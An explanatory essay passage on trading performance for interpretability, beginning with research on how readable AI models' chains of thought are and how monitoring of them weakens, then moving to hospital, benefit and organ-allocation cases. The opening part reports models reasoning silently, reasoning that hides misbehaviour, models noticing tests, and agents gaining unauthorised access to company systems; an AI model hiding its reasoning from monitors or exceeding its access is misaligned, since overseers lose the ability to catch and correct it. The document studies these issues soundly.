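Training that rewards only results does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning in ordinary English. Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became far more common during training. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports his estimate that these words were close to their normal meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to interpret. This is one reader's estimate, but high average legibility scores could hide this kind of drift.

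Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models maths problems and did not let them show any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed at most six-minute problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

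OpenAI has traced part of this change to how it builds models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without text if they were better at predicting text before any further training, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). Such a model runs its internal results through the same layers several times before writing a word, so it depends less on text as working memory.

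Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had called the lack of such control reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues regard both measures as imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

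A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still write clear English when it has the chance, but readers can no longer be sure that the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. Legibility scores can therefore be high even as faithfulness declines.

### Choosing a less capable model

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, suggest that developers consider how readable a model's reasoning is when they decide which models to train and release. If readability deteriorates during training, developers might return to an earlier version of the model. They might also reject an architecture that reasons without text. Either choice would bring the same kind of performance loss as using decision trees. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes another trade-off, which it calls a "monitorability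 tax". Developers may have to avoid training the reasoning text directly, even where such training would improve the agent, because too much of it makes the text less informative.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, an earlier version of an agent completes 700 and the latest version completes 760, and that each attempts something harmful in 10. Reviewers can follow the earlier version's reasoning and stop eight of its harmful attempts, but they can't follow the latest version's reasoning and stop only four. The latest version therefore completes 60 more tasks but also takes four more harmful actions (six instead of two). The earlier version is the better choice if each harmful action is worse than 15 unfinished tasks.

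The comparison changes if newer models also behave better. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. If the latest version attempts harm in only three tasks and reviewers still stop 40% of attempts, on average 1.8 get through, fewer than with the earlier version. Giving up 60 completed tasks to use the earlier version would then gain nothing. But the developer has to know that the number of attempts is three, and reading the model's reasoning is one way to find out. Korbak and colleagues note that such reasoning has revealed when models recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

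Training might also restore some of the monitorability that other training has removed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for making the model's output much easier to guess. The method made reasoning more monitorable in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. In other models, it helped programs predict unsafe responses. But because the method directly rewards reasoning for predicting the output, the purchasing agent's sentence about prices would score well even if it were false. Bakker and Anwar also report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence of greater faithfulness.

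### Is readable reasoning worth its cost?

The argument for keeping reasoning readable, even at some loss of performance, depends on which actions people most need to catch. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious harms would require long planning, which a transformer has to do at least partly in text. They add that models have often stated plainly what they were doing, for example that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Readable reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They cite OpenAI agents that spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. Investigators can learn from records of actions which systems an agent entered, but usually not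 what it was trying to achieve.

Critics can object that people would be giving up performance for text that may be unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety. They reply that monitors can still catch some misbehaviour from a partial record, and that a model can't leave out all its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without text. This reply is sound for tasks that a transformer can't do without writing, but there are fewer of these as models become able to do more silently. The jump from six minutes to 40 is therefore evidence against relying on it for long, at least for mathematics. Results on maths problems don't show how much silent reasoning a harmful plan would need.

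A developer that gives up performance to keep reasoning readable may also lose customers to one that doesn't. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Customers have little reason to prevent such a race, because they benefit from the extra completed tasks while the harm may fall on other people. Most also can't compare how readable the reasoning is. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. Publishing the full text could backfire, since Korbak and colleagues expect that developers would come under pressure to train it to look safe.

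Competition is a reason to set common rules more than a reason to think that readable reasoning isn't worth the lost performance. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice requires developers to report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. That would let a regulator see a decline, but it wouldn't require developers to keep reasoning readable.

Reasoning without text may work better, because words can convey only a little of what a network computes internally. Researchers are developing models that do more of their reasoning in numbers, and if these turn out to be much more capable, insisting on text will mean giving up more. Korbak and colleagues say that training the reasoning directly might make a model much better behaved but slightly less monitorable, and that developers could then reasonably accept that trade-off. They also suggest studying hybrid models, which would do some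 of their reasoning in numbers and the rest in readable text.

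## When a worse but explicable policy is justified

A hospital, a benefits office and a company that builds agents may all consider giving up some performance so that people can understand a policy. They do not all need the same kind of understanding. A doctor may want to read the rule itself, while a worker beside a robot may only need it to move as expected. Each of the following conditions counts in favour of accepting a worse policy, but they call for different things:

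| Condition | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| The measured loss is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it | An interpretable policy |
| Understanding lets people find and correct serious faults | An interpretable policy |
| People have to coordinate with the agent | Expected behaviour |
| People have to act on a decision about them, or contest it | A true post-hoc explanation, or an interpretable policy if nobody can give one |
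| People disagree about the goal | An interpretable policy, or at least an open statement of the goal |

### What counts in favour

Uncertainty about which policy is better does not by itself justify choosing the card. Suppose a hospital estimates from its records that the network saves one more patient in 100 than the card, with a standard error of two patients. The true difference could easily be zero, and the optimizer's curse has probably inflated the estimate, so the card might save just as many patients. But leaving the optimizer's curse aside, these figures still make it about 69% likely that the network is better, so the hospital should use the network if it cares only about survival.

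This condition is also easier to meet when a hospital measures less carefully. A small study might find the same lead of one patient, but with a range from nine more survivors per 100 under the card to 11 fewer. A safer condition requires that the hospital would accept even the worst plausible loss. This amounts to ε-optimality with an allowance for estimation error.

Reading a policy is most useful when a fault would be serious and the test data would not reveal it, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. In such cases the policy itself should be interpretable, because a surrogate may omit the fault and training an agent to meet expectations may hide it. The case for reading AlphaFold's network is weaker, because laboratory experiments can expose its mistakes. Interpretability also helps less if nobody with the right knowledge has time to examine the policy, since people who can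 see how a model works do not reliably notice its errors.

A worse policy can be justified when people share a road or a task with an agent, because they have to guess its next move. They can do that as long as it behaves as they expect. In the chess experiments, engines that allowed for a weak partner's likely moves won more team games than a stronger engine that didn't. This justification no longer applies when people and the agent can work apart. It can also be outweighed when the behaviour people expect is dangerous, such as a car braking on sleet instead of changing lane.

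A person who has lost a benefit needs to know which rule and which facts the office used, so that she can appeal or qualify next time. A post-hoc explanation is enough if it is true. Buijsman discusses Henin and Le Métayer's proposal that people contest a decision by suggesting a different dividing line between approval and refusal, which the office then tests against its own. He objects that nobody is sure where an opaque system's existing line runs, so it is hard to say why the alternative would be better. Approved claims don't need such an explanation, because the recipients have nothing to contest.

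People may not notice that a recommendation assumes a goal they don't share. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorts chemotherapy treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Treatments may differ in how they trade length of life against comfort, so these labels contain a value judgement that a patient might reject. An interpretable policy would show her the trade-off, but the program could instead predict survival and side effects for each treatment and leave the choice to her. An opaque network could make those predictions, because it would no longer have to make the disputed judgement.

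### What counts against

If a randomised trial shows that the network saves five more patients in every 100, a hospital needs a very strong reason to use the card. But the trial has to be relevant to that hospital. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that trial results carry over less well for machine learning than for drugs, because a model can do much worse with different patients, even at another hospital in the same city. A card learned from data may also fail in a new hospital, but the staff can see which threshold to question.

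Quick and reliable feedback reduces the need to understand a policy. If a program forecasts a shop's sales, the staff find out the next day how wrong it was and can correct it from its errors alone. Feedback in intensive care is much less informative, because a patient's death doesn't show whether a different dose would have saved her.

The risk of misleading explanations counts more against post-hoc explanations than against interpretable policies. In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu acknowledge that critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they create false confidence. They suggest calling them "interpretative" rather than "explanatory", and add that reliable benefits matter more in medicine than certainty about causes. But an explanation can still be false under the new label, and a claimant who receives a false one may spend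 her only appeal on the wrong point. She would be better off hearing that the office cannot explain its decision.

It also matters who bears the loss. Prince and Savulescu imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system recommends a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, while her doctor suggests another that has a 50% chance of working but comes with an explanation. After years without answers, she may reasonably choose the explained treatment and accept the lower chance for herself. A hospital that withheld the opaque system from everyone would impose the same loss on patients who never agreed to it.

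### Counting expected lives

The following constructed example shows how the possibility of a fault can outweigh a known loss. An opaque policy would save 20 more lives than the best interpretable policy. Each policy has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cost 400 lives unless someone catches it in time. The number of lives that interpretability saves on average is

p × C × d

where p is the chance of a fault, C is the number of lives it would cost, and d is how much interpretability raises the chance of catching it.

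| Increase in the chance of catching the fault | Expected lives saved | Lives given up | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percentage points | 24 | 20 | Interpretable, by 4 |
| 50 percentage points | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 40 percentage points | 16 | 20 | Opaque, by 4 |

The choice depends on how much more likely experts are to catch the fault by reading the interpretable policy than tests are to catch it in the opaque one. Suppose the experts would catch it 80% of the time and the tests 20%, as in the 60-point case. If better tests raised the second figure to 40%, the difference would fall to 40 points and the opaque policy would become the better choice. Anyone who proposes giving up 20 lives for interpretability should therefore first ask what the same effort would achieve in testing.

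The 10% is the weakest figure in the example, because nobody can measure how likely an unknown fault is. It is more useful to calculate how likely a fault must be for the interpretable policy to be better. With a 60-point increase, the chance must be above about 8.3%. If the chance is 5%, even a 100-point increase would only make the two policies equal.

The calculation also leaves out how the losses are distributed. The 20 lives are lost whether or not there is a fault, and in nine cases out of ten there is none. A health service might still choose to guard against a disaster that kills 400 people, particularly if they would all belong to one minority, but an average does not reflect how many people die at once or whether they belong to the same group.

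Most importantly, the calculation omits any claim people have to reasons regardless of outcomes. If an institution owes people reasons for its decisions, as Vredenburgh and Lazar argue, an opaque policy may wrong them even when it saves more lives. The calculation can include this claim only if someone first decides how many lives it is worth. Otherwise, it can show only how many expected lives would be lost by respecting the claim, which is four in the 40-point case. A defender of the claim then has to explain why the people who would die could not reasonably object.

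### Criteria from philosophers, doctors and regulators

Prince and Savulescu argue that the only necessary conditions for justifiably using an opaque system in health care are accuracy and reliability, meaning that it does at least as well as doctors in rigorous tests. They do not think this is sufficient, and expect a hospital will usually need at least one further reason, such as urgency, a doctor who reviews the advice, or a shortage of doctors in a remote area. When a decision needs the patient's input or raises difficult ethical questions, they would give up "some minor degree of accuracy" for an explanation, but they don't say how much is minor.

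Prince and Savulescu's accuracy requirement compares the opaque system with doctors, not with the best interpretable model. A network could therefore meet it even if the card did equally well. They do say that, other things being equal, we should choose the system whose results people can explain. Their criteria help a hospital decide whether it may use the network, but offer little guidance on how many lives it may give up to use the card.

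*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors in the US, expects clinical AI to be explainable, with exceptions that are "rare and justified". Under its policy, explainable systems and exceptions both need evidence of safety and efficacy, and an explanation is no substitute for a randomised trial. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and an independent body rather than the developer should judge whether a system is explainable.

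An opaque network with an adequate explanation could satisfy this policy, so the model itself need not be interpretable. The AMA, like Prince and Savulescu, might also accept an unexplained network with excellent trial results. They would more likely disagree about one that performs only as well as doctors. Prince and Savulescu could accept it for a remote clinic, for example, while the AMA would want to know why the clinic couldn't have an explainable system.

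Regulators also differ on opaque AI. According to Prince and Savulescu, Australia's regulator of medical products considers it not transparent enough to approve. Under non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it enables health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Opaque software that fails this test is still allowed, but it must meet the rules for devices.

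The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations in its *Summary of the tasks to undertake* to choose a model with the right level of interpretability for its use and its impact on the person concerned. This allows for differences between a film recommendation and a refused loan, but it gives a lender no way to decide how much accuracy to give up. According to the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

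### Emergency treatment

A patient in septic shock usually can't consider an explanation, and the doctor has little time to give one. Prince and Savulescu point out that doctors in life-threatening emergencies generally don't need informed consent, because waiting for it would cause harm. They conclude that an accurate and reliable opaque system is likely to be justifiable when a case is both urgent and serious.

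The FDA regards the lack of time as a reason for more scrutiny. According to the training provider CITI Program, software for urgent, critical decisions generally fails the FDA's test of independent review because clinicians have no time to review it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. This could matter for vasopressin, since doctors may reconsider over several hours whether to start it.

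These two positions are compatible. Urgency makes an explanation at the bedside less useful and evidence collected beforehand more important. But reading a policy before anyone uses it is still just as valuable, because experts can take months to do it. Without a trial, the imaginary hospital has good reason to prefer the card. Once a trial at similar hospitals shows that clearly more patients survive under the network, the hospital should use the network.

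### Refusal of a benefit

The case for explanation is much stronger when an office refuses someone a benefit. The claimant has to decide what to do next and usually can't apply elsewhere. The office also gets poor feedback, because many people it wrongly refuses never appeal. The main objection is that a less accurate policy may wrongly refuse more people, none of whom agreed to bear that loss. An office can avoid much of this conflict by letting an opaque model approve claims and having people decide the rest, as Buijsman's health insurer does.

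Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the American Medical Association (AMA) will press for laws requiring US health insurers to give doctors and patients the "specific clinical logic" of any AI tool used to refuse treatment, along with its sources and version history. The AMA also wants audits at least once a year and after any material change. An insurer could hardly meet the first demand with a network whose logic nobody can state. It would need an interpretable policy for refusals, or a person who decides them for reasons of their own rather than only signing off the network's decisions.

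### A robot among warehouse workers

Suppose a warehouse has 20 workers who each move 30 crates an hour. Its robot moves 110 crates an hour if it always takes the quickest route, or 100 if it keeps to marked lanes. If the workers slow down by 2% because they can't tell where the robot will go, they move 12 fewer crates an hour in total, which is more than the 10 the robot gains by taking the quickest route. Keeping to the lanes is therefore better even if injuries are ignored.

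The workers need the robot to behave as they expect, but they don't need its policy to be interpretable. Someone who is carrying a crate and has a second to step aside has no time to read a decision tree. At night, when the robot works alone, it can take the quickest routes. The engineers who have to make sure it always stops for people need something they can check, but this doesn't have to be the whole policy. They could add a simple rule that stops the robot whenever a sensor detects someone close by, and leave the choice of route to an opaque network. The workers should have a say in how cautious that rule is, because they face the danger while the company benefits from faster deliveries.

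### Allocation of scarce organs

When there are too few livers for transplant, both accuracy and reasons matter a great deal, and some patients lose whatever the policy. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, compare three ways of deciding who receives a liver:

| System | How it works | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| MELD, used in most countries | Estimates the risk of dying soon without a transplant from three blood-test results | How much each result counts |
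| The UK's transplant benefit system | Uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient to direct livers to where they will last longest | How much each fact counts, though the total is harder to follow |
| Neural networks | Predict how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient | No measure of how much each fact counts |

Rueda and colleagues accept that the networks predict more accurately than the linear models. But moving from MELD to either of the others also changes the goal, from helping the patients in most danger to getting the most out of each liver. More accurate predictions can't show which goal is fairer. A network may also infer facts that its designers deliberately left out, such as where a patient lives, from combinations of medical data. Nobody could then tell how much those facts had influenced the result.

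For these reasons, Rueda and colleagues hold that fair procedure calls for explanations. They worry less about opaque models that only set the order of treatment. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, every patient gets one, so accuracy may matter more than explanation. The case for an explanation is stronger when some patients will receive nothing. This distinction is less useful when waiting is dangerous, because a patient who is third in line may die before her turn.

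Babic and colleagues take a similar view of scarce dialysis machines. In a passage quoted by HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they say they might accept a less accurate but interpretable model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". However, the lower accuracy harms patients, and some may die as a result. The citizens' juries clearly put accuracy first for matching kidneys, and Rueda and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to overestimate the value of explanations.

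Part of the conflict disappears if the transplant service separates prediction from decision, as Rueda and colleagues recommend. It could use a network to estimate how long a liver would last in each patient, then publish how it weighs that estimate against urgency and time spent waiting. Prince and Savulescu also recommend that people audit each decision before it takes effect. A patient could then learn why she ranked third, but not why the network gave her a low estimate. It seems reasonable to accept an unexplained estimate only if the network is clearly more accurate than a readable model and tests show that irrelevant facts have little influence on its estimates.

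### Combining simple and opaque models

An opaque model may be the most accurate overall without being better in every case. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) therefore combines an opaque model with two short sets of rules, one for answering yes and one for answering no. The combined model checks each case against the yes rules, then the no rules, and uses the opaque model only if neither set matches. Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the rules decide the model's "transparency", and they plot how much accuracy is lost as this share grows. Their method needs only the opaque model's predictions, so it works even if a supplier keeps the model secret.

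Suppose a hybrid policy uses rules for 700 of 1,000 patients and a network for the other 300. The rules are wrong about 35 of their 700 patients, where the network would have been wrong about 28. The network is wrong about 60 of its 300. The hybrid therefore makes 95 mistakes, seven more than the network would make alone, but 700 patients get a decision with reasons that anyone can read, and these are the real reasons rather than a reconstruction.

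The other 300 patients are probably the difficult cases, for which people may most want reasons. A benefits office might do better to divide cases by outcome, so that no refusal depends on the network. Wang and Lin's hybrid makes single predictions. In a sequence of decisions, the simple rules would affect which situations the network faced later, so someone would have to test the two parts together.

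Opaque models can also help people discover simple rules. Grote and Buchholz suggest that breakthroughs in science often come first from complex models, after which researchers learn which parts matter and build simpler models that are about as accurate. They admit that nobody has yet done this with AlphaFold. The learned policy in the vasopressin study may be easier to simplify, because much of its apparent benefit may come simply from starting the drug early.

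A trial could compare that policy with ordinary care and with a card that sets a similarly early threshold. If the card did as well as the learned policy, the hospital would no longer have to choose between better survival and a policy people can understand. If it did worse, the hospital would know roughly how many more patients die when it uses the card instead of the learned policy. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* predicts that doctors and patients will need explanations most while a tool is new. That is a reason to try the card first if the hospital has to act before the trial results arrive.
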